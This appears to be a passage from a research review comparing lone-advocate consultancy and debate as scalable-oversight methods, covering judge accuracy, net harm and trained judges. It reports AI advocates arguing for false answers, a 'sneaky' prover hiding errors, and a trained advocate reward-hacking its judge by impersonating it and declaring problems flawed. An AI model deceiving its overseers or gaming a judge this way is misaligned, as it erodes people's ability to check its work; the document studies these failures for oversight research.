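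Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts for every wrong human verdict. In 74% of the mistakes made with a lone advocate, the advocate was dishonest and the judge failed to draw out key evidence. Only 14% involved a judge going along with a dishonest advocate who offered no plausible evidence. One mistake could have several causes. Most of these judges asked sensible questions but received selective answers. When no contrary evidence turned up, they could not tell whether none existed or the advocate was hiding it.

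People also responded to differences in persuasiveness. On a separate batch of 32 questions, they judged two weaker advocates, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. People's accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest cases with these advocates than with GPT-4-Turbo. A stronger advocate can widen that difference by helping in honest cases as much as it hurts in dishonest ones, so this result does not establish that people's average accuracy falls as advocates improve.

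### The line through the decline

Khan and colleagues plotted the model judge's accuracy against the advocate's win rate for a larger set of advocates and fitted a line to the points. Before fitting the line, they added a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, because a judge who always sides with an advocate that argues equally often for correct and incorrect answers will be right half the time. No advocate produced that point, and it strongly influences the fitted line because it lies so far to the right.

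An invented example shows how strongly the extra point can affect the fitted line. Four advocates have win rates of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and the judge is 65% accurate with each, so persuasiveness makes no difference to accuracy. After the extra point is added, the best-fitting line falls by 0.4 percentage points of accuracy for each percentage point of win rate, and the correlation is −0.93. The slope of such a line is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises.

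Other evidence supports the decline itself. The researchers drew a line only where the p-value was below 0.05, and accuracy also fell when they plotted it directly against the number of drafts, without any added point. The steepness of the decline remains uncertain, as does whether it continues in a straight line at win rates that no advocate reached.

The added point is also above the model judge's unaided score of 48%. A falling line that ends at 50% cannot drop below 48%, so this plot could not have predicted net harm for this judge at any level of persuasiveness. A judge who is guessing has little accuracy to lose, so the absence of predicted harm is not evidence that lone advocates are safe.

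### Stronger judges and verified quotations

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the full story. The lone advocate therefore recovered (54 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or about 13%, of the performance gap. Debate recovered about 62%, with the judge scoring 75.6%. Khan and colleagues had no full-text score of their own for people, so they cited 89% from the creators of QuALITY, which they considered a lower bound for their filtered questions. Using that figure, a lone advocate recovered 62% of the gap for human judges. The recovery would be 45% if people with the story could answer every question.

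On the 400 questions, better judge models with a lone advocate recovered less of the gap between their accuracy alone and their accuracy with the story. That share can fall without any loss of accuracy, so the result doesn't show that capable judges are more vulnerable. Suppose two judges both score 48% alone and 54% with the advocate, but one scores 75% with the story and the other 92.5%. The first recovers 22% of the gap and the second 13%, though the advocate helped them equally. The finding does suggest that a judge's extra ability mostly goes unused when the evidence comes from one side.

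Taking a majority vote over several judgements by GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy in debate by four points, but lowered it by up to half a point when the judge heard a lone advocate. Voting cancels out random errors, so the judge's errors with a lone advocate were probably systematic, with the same argument misleading it on most readings.

Khan and colleagues compared three versions of the procedure, in which the advocate could offer only quotations, only arguments in its own words, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. As one would expect, taking away the verified quotations made it easier for a dishonest advocate to lie. More surprisingly, the judge was less accurate when the advocate added commentary to the quotations than when it offered only quotations. This fits the theory that persuaders do harm by supplying an interpretation,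 although an advocate limited to quotations also has less room to mislead in other ways.

This dependence on verification limits how far the favourable averages apply. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verification, an advocate could invent an alternative story in which its answer is correct, and a judge who cannot see the text could not find out. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing much more capable systems will have anything as reliable as an automatic quotation checker. A system might have information that appears in no quotable source, or the dispute might be about an inference from undisputed facts.

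### Questions the judge can see in full

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when the judge has the same information as the advocate. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the advocate, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Every judge also answered the questions directly.

In three of the nine tasks, there was a text the judge could not see. These tasks used true-or-false questions about Wikipedia articles, very hard science questions, and QuALITY. For the science questions, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Five tasks hid nothing from the judge and covered exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the explanation. The ninth used college-level questions with images that both the advocate and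 the judge could see.

The clearest net harm came on questions with images, where the judge was significantly less accurate after hearing a lone advocate than when it answered directly. Of the models used, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so it judged arguments from another copy of itself. The result shows that an advocate can lower a judge's accuracy without being more capable than the judge, but it is poor evidence about weak judges overseeing strong systems.

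On the five text-only tasks with shared information, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less accurate after a debate than when they answered directly. Judges were even less accurate with a lone advocate than with debate, so these two must have done worse with a lone advocate than unaided. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Those two judges could have done worse with a lone advocate than with debate and still done better than they did alone.

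On the tasks with a hidden text, the results resembled those of Khan and colleagues. Judges were most accurate when they could read the text themselves, and all but Gemma 7B did better with debate than with a lone advocate or no help. The results for assigned sides are the same in the first version of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, from July 2024, and the version published at NeurIPS.

Even debate can fail when the judge knows as much as the debaters. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 debate questions from ten benchmarks in front of a GPT-4 judge. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate than the same model using the best method of answering alone. They attribute this to the judge being able to work out the problem itself and disregard the transcript. But disregarding the transcript would leave accuracy unchanged, so the lower scores imply that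 the debaters sometimes talked the judge out of correct answers.

### Why the type of task matters

The net-harm condition explains why the same kind of advocate can help on one task and harm on the other. Suppose that honest advocates correct 78% of judges who would have been wrong, and dishonest ones mislead 60% of judges who would have been right. These swing rates are invented, but they would raise a judge's accuracy from 48% to 54%, which fits the model judge's result on the hidden stories. With the same rates, a judge who scores 80% alone would fall to 64%.

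A loss of 16 points is probably an overestimate, since a judge who knows the subject should be harder to mislead. Carro and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which also scored above 80% without assistance, lost about eight points.

The hidden-text tasks also let the advocate give the judge useful information. An honest advocate can quote the decisive line, and even a dishonest one must reveal parts of the story. When the judge can already see the whole problem, an honest advocate can offer only better reasoning, which the judge may not need or may be unable to follow.

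Two features of the experiments probably make dishonest advocates look less dangerous than they could be. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random from those available, whereas the QuALITY questions used the most tempting one, which is easier to defend. Training models to be honest may also have this effect, because they often argue badly for answers they can tell are wrong, which makes the judge look more discerning. In early trials on other datasets, Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded or pointed out errors in their own arguments. Rewording a small part of the lone advocate's instructions led it to concede on an additional 3% of questions.

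The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Letting them reason first either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy, depending on the procedure, so the lack of written reasoning does not seem to explain their mistakes. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning can crowd out better reasoning from the advocate. This would hurt accuracy when the advocate is honest but help protect the judge from a dishonest one.

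These experiments do not test whether a lone advocate does more damage as it becomes more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues varied the speakers' strength only in debate, where judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were stronger, mainly on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge.

### Scoring the incentive to be honest

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to comparing oversight procedures by judge accuracy. They imagine a judge who believes whatever answer the system chooses. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well while exercising no oversight.

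They consider both usual baselines weak. An unaided judge on a hidden-text task has less information than a judge who hears quotations from the text, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the extra information. Like Kenton and colleagues, they think standard consultancy is too easy to beat, because in half the cases the judge hears only the wrong side.

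This is a good reason not to rank oversight procedures by how far they exceed either baseline, but the unaided judge is still a valid comparison for net harm. An advocate who can quote from a story the judge cannot see can easily improve on the judge's unaided accuracy, so the gains on QuALITY are less impressive than they look. For the same reason, it is more serious when a judge does worse with an advocate than without one.

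Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an advocate gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenters run each question twice, once with an advocate for the true answer and once with an advocate for the false one. In each run, the advocate's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the advocate's answer. Then

agent score difference = log(belief in the truthful advocate's answer) − log(belief in the lying advocate's answer)

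If the judge gives a truthful advocate's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying advocate's answer 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Because this difference is positive, an advocate trained to maximise its score would have some incentive to tell the truth.

The same example shows why the difference does not measure accuracy. A judge who picks the more probable answer would side with the advocate in both runs and be right only half the time. If the probabilities were instead 0.51 for the truthful advocate's answer and 0.49 for the liar's, the same judge would be right in both runs. Yet the difference would be only 0.04, because an advocate would do almost as well by lying as by telling the truth.

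Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used three stronger models as the advocate and tested two of them both with and without a calculator, making five versions in all. For the results below, they replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score, so the difference can range from −2 to 2. They calculated the unaided judge's figure as though the advocate were rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believed.

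| Procedure | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Lone advocate questioned by the judge | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

When the judge could question a lone advocate, honesty earned the advocate only slightly more reward than lying. A system trained this way would have a much weaker incentive to be truthful than one rewarded for agreeing with the unaided judge.

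The last column comes closer to showing net harm. It scores the judge's probabilities by squared error, with higher scores being better, and a judge who answers "50%" to everything scores −0.5. After questioning a lone advocate, the judge scored below −0.5 and much lower than it did alone. Even a single argument with no questions lowered the score. By the benchmark's formula, the unaided judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%, so its score had a lot of room to fall.

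These figures depend on an assumption about how often the advocate lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues assumed that an advocate argues for the truth more often when honesty is better rewarded, rather than fixing the dishonest share at one half. Applied to the average differences in the table, their formula gives a dishonesty rate of about 42% for the questioned advocate and about 23% for the single-argument advocate. The questioned advocate therefore looks worse partly because it is assumed to lie more often. The experiment is also small, with one judge model, and the researchers describe it as a demonstration.

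### Whether questioning the advocate helps

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the poor result to the conversation itself, suggesting that questions give the advocate more opportunities to manipulate the judge. But they also gave the two advocates different instructions. They told the questioned advocate that its sole goal was to convince and that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct. They told the single-argument advocate to argue as well as it could, without explicitly permitting incorrect arguments. This difference may have made the questioned advocate more dishonest, which could explain the result.

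Other experiments give conflicting results on whether questions help. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate with more rounds of questioning a lone advocate, and that honest and dishonest advocates both became less persuasive. They suggest that a judge who keeps asking questions defers less. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Hidden texts do not explain the conflict. Questions should be more useful when the advocate can reveal information from a text the judge can't see, but Kenton and colleagues also used hidden texts in three of their tasks.

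The decline with persuasiveness did not appear on the mathematics problems either. When the judge questioned the advocate, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant relationship between an advocate's overall score and the strength of its incentive to be honest. The estimated slope was negative in two versions of the procedure and positive in the other two. When the advocate gave a single argument, more persuasive advocates had a stronger incentive to be honest. The study tested only five advocates and used a measure other than accuracy, so these results do not contradict the earlier finding, but they give no reason to assume that the decline holds on every task.

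### Newer models

More recent experiments suggest that newer judges still follow a lone advocate too readily. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged more accurately when the advocate was correct, but much less accurately when it was incorrect. The eight-point loss in Carro and colleagues occurred with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. A stronger model solved a problem and then defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, and the judge could see each one in full. Working alone, the stronger models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, depending on the model and task. The advocate therefore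 probably defended a wrong solution in between about a quarter and two fifths of cases, even though nobody had assigned it a wrong answer.

For comparison, judges also assessed solutions without any defence. The defence made them more willing to accept solutions, whether right or wrong. On the puzzles, the advocate's explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions, but also led them to approve more incorrect ones.

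Whether a push to accept the solution helps a judge should depend on which mistakes the judge makes alone. Given only the solution, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct answers, so some encouragement to accept could improve its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen judge tended to accept too much, so the same encouragement would add to their main error. The same advocate could therefore affect two judges differently even if their unaided accuracy is equal.

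Adding a critic, a second model that checked the solution and could disagree with it, reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings of advocate and judge. It barely changed how often they rejected correct ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and adding it did not help. In the programming tasks, judges still did worse with a second independent advocate than with debate in the pairing where debate had helped.

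Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges had verified the solution for themselves at least as often when they heard a defence as when they saw only the solution. Because the review covered only correct verdicts, it does not show whether judges also checked the wrong solutions they accepted. On the puzzles, the researchers traced most errors to judges adopting the advocate's view of the problem. A judge who does this can check a solution carefully against the advocate's own rule and still approve a wrong answer.

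Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues made the same lone advocate more persuasive while holding the judge and questions fixed. Their results are evidence about how newer judges respond to one-sided arguments, but they do not show whether the decline that Khan and colleagues measured with GPT-4-Turbo also occurs with newer models.

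## Experiments that train the advocate or the judge

Most of the advocates so far were prompted rather than trained, and a model told to defend a falsehood may do it badly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, prompted a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, and it sometimes said that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. A dishonest advocate also has to know the correct answer to avoid it, so the training method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives that answer to its misleading speaker. Training can make an advocate a better liar because it rewards whatever persuades the judge.

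The model judges were also handicapped because they never found out which of their verdicts were wrong. Training on true answers would let a judge learn how the advocate behaves, as the value-of-information argument requires. Training the judge is the remedy if lone advocates do net harm only to frozen judges, which do not learn while the advocate is optimised against them. If lone advocates also harm judges who have learned how they behave, the problem is that the judges hear only one side.

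### Four cells of an image

An image experiment from 2026 separates these explanations with a judge simple enough to retrain from scratch. It extends a demonstration in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 paper on debate. The judge is a small neural network that sorts images into ten classes, such as handwritten digits. A grid divides each image into 36 cells, and the judge sees only four of them. The advocate sees the whole image, names a class and chooses the four cells.

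The advocate chooses which class to argue for and is not rewarded for being right. At full strength, it considers all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and picks the set and class that make the judge most confident. The cells it shows are always genuine, so it can mislead the judge only by which ones it selects. For example, four cells from the stem of a 9 might look like a 1.

The experimenters trained the judge on random sets of cells and then froze it. The advocate ranked every set by the judge's confidence and drew one at random from the top of the ranking. They varied the advocate's strength by changing how many sets it drew from, from one (full strength) to all 58,905 (a random choice of cells). The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in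 which every class has the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

There are two measures of accuracy. Selection accuracy is how often the advocate names the true class, so it equals one minus the dishonest share. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's top choice is the true class after seeing the four cells. The frozen judge does not see which class the advocate named. At full strength the two measures are equal, because the advocate names whichever class the judge will pick.

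As the advocate grew stronger, selection accuracy fell on all six datasets, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. On whitened FashionMNIST, the dishonest share rose from 27.5% to 49.4%, close to the 50% set by experiments that assign the advocate a side. On five datasets, judge accuracy rose while the advocate was finding more informative cells, then fell once the advocate was finding cells that fooled the judge. On ordinary MNIST, it rose throughout.

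| Images | Judge, four random cells | Judge, advocate at its most helpful strength | Judge, advocate at full strength | Advocate's named class, random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 79.5% | 72.0% | 94.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 76.7% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.6% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 44.4% | 40.9% | 49.1% |
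| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 44.4% |

The last column is the starting point from which selection accuracy fell, not the judge's unaided accuracy. To name a class at zero strength, the advocate averages the judge's probabilities over all 58,905 sets of cells, which together cover the whole image, while an unaided judge would be limited to four cells. The first column is a fairer measure of unaided accuracy because it gives the same judge the same amount of evidence with nobody choosing it. A judge with no cells would be right about 10% of the time, so almost any advocate would look helpful by comparison.

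The strongest advocate left the judge less accurate than four random cells did on one of the six datasets, whitened FashionMNIST, where accuracy fell from 55.6% to 50.6%. The loss is real for this judge, since the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point. The half-point gain on whitened CIFAR-10 is too small to count as help. On the other four datasets, the judge was still more accurate with the strongest advocate than with random cells, by as much as 30 points on MNIST.

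On whitened FashionMNIST, an advocate of moderate strength raised the judge's accuracy 7.6 points above the unaided figure, and the strongest one lowered it to 5 points below. In Khan and colleagues' data, accuracy also declined with stronger advocates but stayed above the unaided figure.

The same frozen judge scored much higher, 96.8% on whitened FashionMNIST, with a different helper. This helper chose cells to make the judge most confident in the class named by a second classifier, which saw the full image. Four cells could therefore carry enough information, but the advocate's objective did not favor choosing those cells.

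### Letting the judge learn

The experimenters then trained judges against the advocate. At each step, the advocate chose the cells that best suited it given the current judge, and training on those cells adjusted the judge slightly towards the true class. To save computation, the advocate now searched only 1,296 random sets of cells for each image.

On MNIST, a trained judge reached 95.8% with the lone advocate, compared with 60.6% on random cells. On whitened FashionMNIST, where the advocate had left the frozen judge worse off overall, a trained judge that could also see the class the advocate named scored 75.5%. A similar judge scored 47.0% on CIFAR-10. The smaller search weakened the advocate, but that cannot explain the improvement, because the frozen judge never exceeded 63.2% on whitened FashionMNIST or 90.4% on MNIST at any setting of the advocate's strength.

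A trained judge can learn to draw inferences from the advocate's choice of evidence. If an advocate that could show any part of the image shows only a stem, the rest of the digit may not support its claim. The frozen judge had seen only random cells, so it could not draw that inference.

When the judge could see the class the advocate named, it learned to adopt that class almost every time, yet its accuracy on MNIST was 94.4%. The judge's confidence still depended on the cells, so a false claim with weak support tended to score badly, and the advocate usually did best by naming the true class. Near-total persuasiveness did little damage because training the judge had kept false claims to about 6% of the total. An advocate with an assigned side could not have adapted to the judge in this way, since it would have had to argue for the wrong answer half the time whatever the judge rewarded.

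The experiment also varied whether the advocate had an opponent. With the frozen judge, adding an opponent that chose half of the cells raised judge accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST from 50.6% to between 62% and 64%, enough to remove the net harm. With trained judges, accuracy was 76.1% under the best form of debate and 75.5% with the lone advocate. Either training the judge or adding an opponent was enough to remove the harm, so the harm on this dataset required both one-sided selection and a judge that did not allow for it.

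Training the judge can also go wrong. In one version, the experimenters trained it to say only whether the advocate's claim was true, not which class the image belonged to. The accuracy of the lone advocate's claims fell to chance, about 10%, while the judge's training error kept shrinking. When nearly every claim is false, a judge can achieve a low error by calling nearly every claim false. The advocate then has little to gain from naming the true class. The experimenters dropped the design.

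These results may not carry over well to people or language. The judge went through the whole training set ten times and received the true label each time, which no human judge could do. The advocate could not invent evidence or tell the judge how to interpret the cells. As a minimal substitute for argument, the experimenters let the advocate attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, and accuracy barely changed. But those symbols had no meaning at first, whereas a judge who hears a sentence is already inclined to believe certain kinds of sentences.

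Honesty also has a greater advantage in image classification than in many other tasks. The class that looks most likely from random cells is usually the true one, while a few random lines from a novel would seldom settle a question about its plot. Each result for a frozen judge comes from a single trained classifier, so nobody knows how often a newly trained judge would lose as much accuracy. The experiment does establish that one-sided evidence need not lower accuracy when the judge has learned how the advocate selects it.

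### Training a model to persuade a frozen judge

The single-speaker baseline run by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues is closer to how companies train language models. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

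As the reward rose, the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. This coefficient is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The accuracy of the advocate's own answers peaked at about 72.6% and then declined, while training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%.

The advocate had found ways to win that had nothing to do with mathematics. It declared some problems flawed and inserted remarks that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the advocate learned to exploit it sooner.

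These tricks also worked on problems the advocate had not trained on. With only a fifth of the training data, performance on new problems fell more for a model trained on true answers than for one trained to win the judge's approval. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. An advocate may therefore need few examples to learn how to fool a particular judge. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, selection without training similarly raised a lone proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy on ten coding questions.

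This is strong evidence that judge error grows under training, but weaker evidence of net harm. The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, so someone who adopted the advocate's answers at their peak would have done about six points better. That advantage shrank as the advocate's accuracy declined. Without the true answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, because the reward was still rising after accuracy had started to fall.

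### A judge with some training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reached a different result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They again used QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and the advocate argued for right and wrong answers equally often. But an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the advocate 72% of the time, even before the advocate was trained to win. To correct this excess trust, they first fine-tuned the judge on 1,611 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies to match human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong. They also instructed the judge to consider whether an advocate with the right answer would have had stronger arguments, and did not train the judge any further after the fine-tuning.

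The advocate was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same answer, and each speech was scored by the judge's confidence in that answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. Speeches were scored the same way whether the answer was right or wrong.

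Training raised the advocate's win rate from 36% to about 50%, while the judge's accuracy, which averaged 68% over 433 questions, showed no trend. If accuracy stayed at 68% throughout, the identity derived earlier, accuracy = *H* + 0.5 − *w*, implies that the judge's accuracy rose from 54% to 68% with honest advocates and fell from 82% to 68% with dishonest ones. The judge was too suspicious at first, and training reduced that suspicion about equally for true and false answers.

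The result contradicts Khan and colleagues less than it seems to. As Arnesen and colleagues point out, the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with its strongest advocates more than 90% of the time. An advocate's win rate of 50% doesn't limit the judge's accuracy, but a win rate of 90% limits it to 60%. The result from a small model that had only just learned to win half its cases is weak evidence of how a much more persuasive model would affect the same judge.

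The advocate showed early signs of learning to exploit the judge. After training, it quoted 70% fewer words from the story, although the researchers call this trend barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the material it quoted had already appeared in its first. Its gains also carried over poorly to a different judge. The correlation between win rates with the fine-tuned judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.51 for versions of the lone advocate, compared with 0.98 for models trained to debate. Some of what the lone advocate learned seems to have been this judge's preferences, though this had not yet lowered the judge's accuracy.

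Further comparisons show how much of the judge's difficulty came from misplaced trust. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate one-sided case for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. Averaging cancels any general tendency to believe or disbelieve advocates. It raised accuracy to 72%, from 68% with a lone advocate. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads both cases together, reached 75%, and debate reached 77%. All the consultancy figures use the same trained advocate. This tendency can therefore explain at most four of the nine points between a lone advocate and debate. Its true share may be smaller, because ensembling also brings in evidence for the other answer.

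Whether 68% is an improvement depends on how well the judge does without an advocate, and published unaided scores on two-answer QuALITY questions differ widely. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% alone in Khan and colleagues' experiment. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports about 67% for a judge based on Claude 2 that saw only the question and the answers. The lone advocate's 68% would be a gain of 20 points over the first score but only about one point over the second. Neither score can replace the missing control, because the models and samples of questions differ.

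### Teaching the judge with true answers

Radhakrishnan, at Anthropic, trained both the model that wrote the arguments and the judge. For each QuALITY question, the model wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the other argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded the arguments that won, while supervised training taught the judge which answer was correct. This setup resembles double consultancy, and the experiment did not include a lone advocate.

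On 500 held-out questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the benefit of hearing the arguments grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. Because the blind judge did not improve, the other judge must have been learning to weigh arguments and not just to guess from the wording of the answers. However, it could compare two rival cases, and learning to notice what a lone advocate has left out may be harder.

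Prover-verifier training is closer to the lone-advocate setting. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A prompt assigned it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convincing. A much smaller model, the verifier, saw one solution at a time and scored how likely it was to be correct. The researchers consider this setup more similar to consultancy than to debate.

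In each round of training, the researchers trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions written by earlier provers, then froze it and trained the prover against it. Given enough steps, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones, but it needed more steps in later rounds. After the initial round, none of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

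Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no assigned role, rewarding it only for being convincing, much like a model trained with RLHF. They ended each round once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The prover generally took longer to fall below 20% against verifiers that had trained for more rounds, and some medium-sized verifiers eventually kept it from doing so for all 8,000 steps. A judge that has learned from past advocates is thus harder to fool, but if it then stops learning, a new advocate may still find a way to fool it.

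People did not get the same protection as the verifiers. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became more accurate on helpful solutions and less accurate on sneaky ones, though the researchers warn that the sneaky-solution test was a pilot with possible design flaws. Unlike the verifiers, the contractors had not trained against the prover, so their position was much like that of a frozen judge. The prover had practised on a small model, and its skill at hiding errors also worked on people. Most adults can solve grade-school problems given time, so a sneaky solution could leave them less accurate than they would be alone, but these figures do not include the contractors' accuracy when working alone.

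### A trained checker with and without an advocate

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) provides the missing comparison for language models. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw a whole Python program and had to decide whether it met its specification. Half the programs were correct, and the other half contained a subtle bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted. In the main single-prover version, GPT-4o exchanged messages with the judge and was rewarded whenever the judge accepted the program, correct or not. GPT-4o was therefore a lone advocate that argued for the wrong answer on half the programs. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that untrained judges sometimes did worse with a lone advocate than with no assistance on tasks like this one, where the judge can see everything.

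The researchers trained both models over eight rounds and also trained a solo checker with no prover. Every procedure they tried beat the solo checker, and the conversation with a single prover was among the best, with an accuracy gain of around 11%. With most procedures, the checker also got fewer programs wrong in all ten repeated attempts than the solo checker did. A one-sided advocate that was wrong half the time did not leave this trained judge worse off than the solo checker.

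The size of the gain is less trustworthy than its direction. The training method kept only the attempts in which the checker had guessed correctly, which made the solo checker even more reluctant to accept programs. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, its average accuracy rose a great deal, while the averages for the procedures with provers changed little. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from training the solo checker badly. A fair test of net harm needs a solo judge trained as well as the assisted one.

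In another task from the same work, a single prover was enough because the checker could ask it the right question. The checker had to decide whether two networks of points and links had the same structure, which is difficult for a small model. It could pick a point in one network and ask the prover to find the matching point in the other. A capable prover can do this reliably if the networks match, but will often fail if they don't. Checkers that could ask these questions became nearly perfect at recognising matching pairs, while those that received only a single message did not improve. Questions about a story or a policy seldom have such a clear test.

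These results favour the view that net harm comes from the judge's failure to learn the procedure rather than from one-sidedness itself. The support is strongest for the image judges, which kept learning as the advocate adapted. It is weaker for language models, because the best comparison has a doubtful control and the judge trained by Arnesen and colleagues never faced a very persuasive advocate. One-sidedness still matters when the judge cannot be retrained, since the frozen image judge did much better when the advocate had an opponent.

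Whether people could learn the same way depends on where their feedback comes from. The trained judges in the image, mathematics and programming experiments all learned from true answers, which are missing when someone most needs a more knowledgeable system's advice. Radhakrishnan proposes training a judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and continuing to train the debaters on a new kind of task. Running that test with a lone advocate, and comparing the results with those of an equally well-trained judge working alone, would show whether what a judge learns about advocates on questions with known answers still protects it on unfamiliar ones.

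## Experiments with human judges and advocates assigned a side

People have judged lone advocates in several experiments. In the oldest, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy. They recruited 19 people to serve as both judges and advocates, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The lone advocate was a person in 96 sessions and GPT-4 in 76. No one judged more than one question about the same story, so judges couldn't use what they learned in one session to answer a question in another.

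Judges were right 74% of the time with human advocates and 80% with GPT-4. Dishonest humans deceived them in 40% of sessions, and dishonest GPT-4 in 13%. Judges were better at catching GPT-4 when it was dishonest (87%) than at believing it when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie but can never be quite sure that an honest advocate isn't lying. GPT-4 also made poor use of the story. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 26% of what it quoted was repetition.

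### Two advocates do not make a trend

Michael and colleagues see a trend in these numbers, with judges' accuracy falling as advocates go from weak AI to skilled humans. This agrees with what Khan and colleagues later found with model judges, but the evidence here is much weaker. The difference is six points, with a standard error of about six, and Michael and colleagues did not find it significant. They also added GPT-4 partway through the project, while the group of participants was changing.

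Even if the difference is real, persuasiveness may not be the cause. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's training in honesty and helpfulness may have made it bad at lying specifically.

The human advocates were also better at defending the truth. If they were honest in half of their sessions, judges must have believed them about 88% of the time in those sessions, compared with 74% for GPT-4. Persuasiveness therefore rose from about 44% with GPT-4 to about 64% with people. Accuracy fell because judges believed people's lies 27 points more often than GPT-4's, but believed their true answers only 14 points more often.

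A hypothetical advocate as convincing as these people when honest, but only as convincing as GPT-4 when dishonest, would win about half its cases. That would make it more persuasive than GPT-4, yet judges would be right about 88% of the time. Replacing GPT-4 with a more persuasive advocate could therefore have raised accuracy.

### Worse than answering "50%"

The judges were far more accurate than chance, but the study's scoring rule also counts confidence and time. Under that rule, saying "50%" at the outset and stopping scores −1, which is better than the judges scored with either human advocates (−1.24) or GPT-4 (−1.16).

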